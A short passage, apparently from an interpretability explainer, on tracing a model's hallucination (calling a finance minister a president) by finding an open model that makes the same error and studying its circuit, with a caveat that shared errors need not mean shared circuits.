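If the Keller error occurs in a closed model, an outsider can look for an open model that makes the same error and trace it there. Different models hallucinate on different questions, so the outsider may have to ask about another minister or another country. The outsider can then use the open model's circuit to predict how the closed model will answer new prompts. If the closed model also calls finance ministers presidents where the text is mostly about a president, both models probably have the same kind of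 overshadowing. That wouldn't show that they share a circuit, since even within one model the head in layer 22 accounted for most of the "prime minister" errors but hardly any of the "president" ones.
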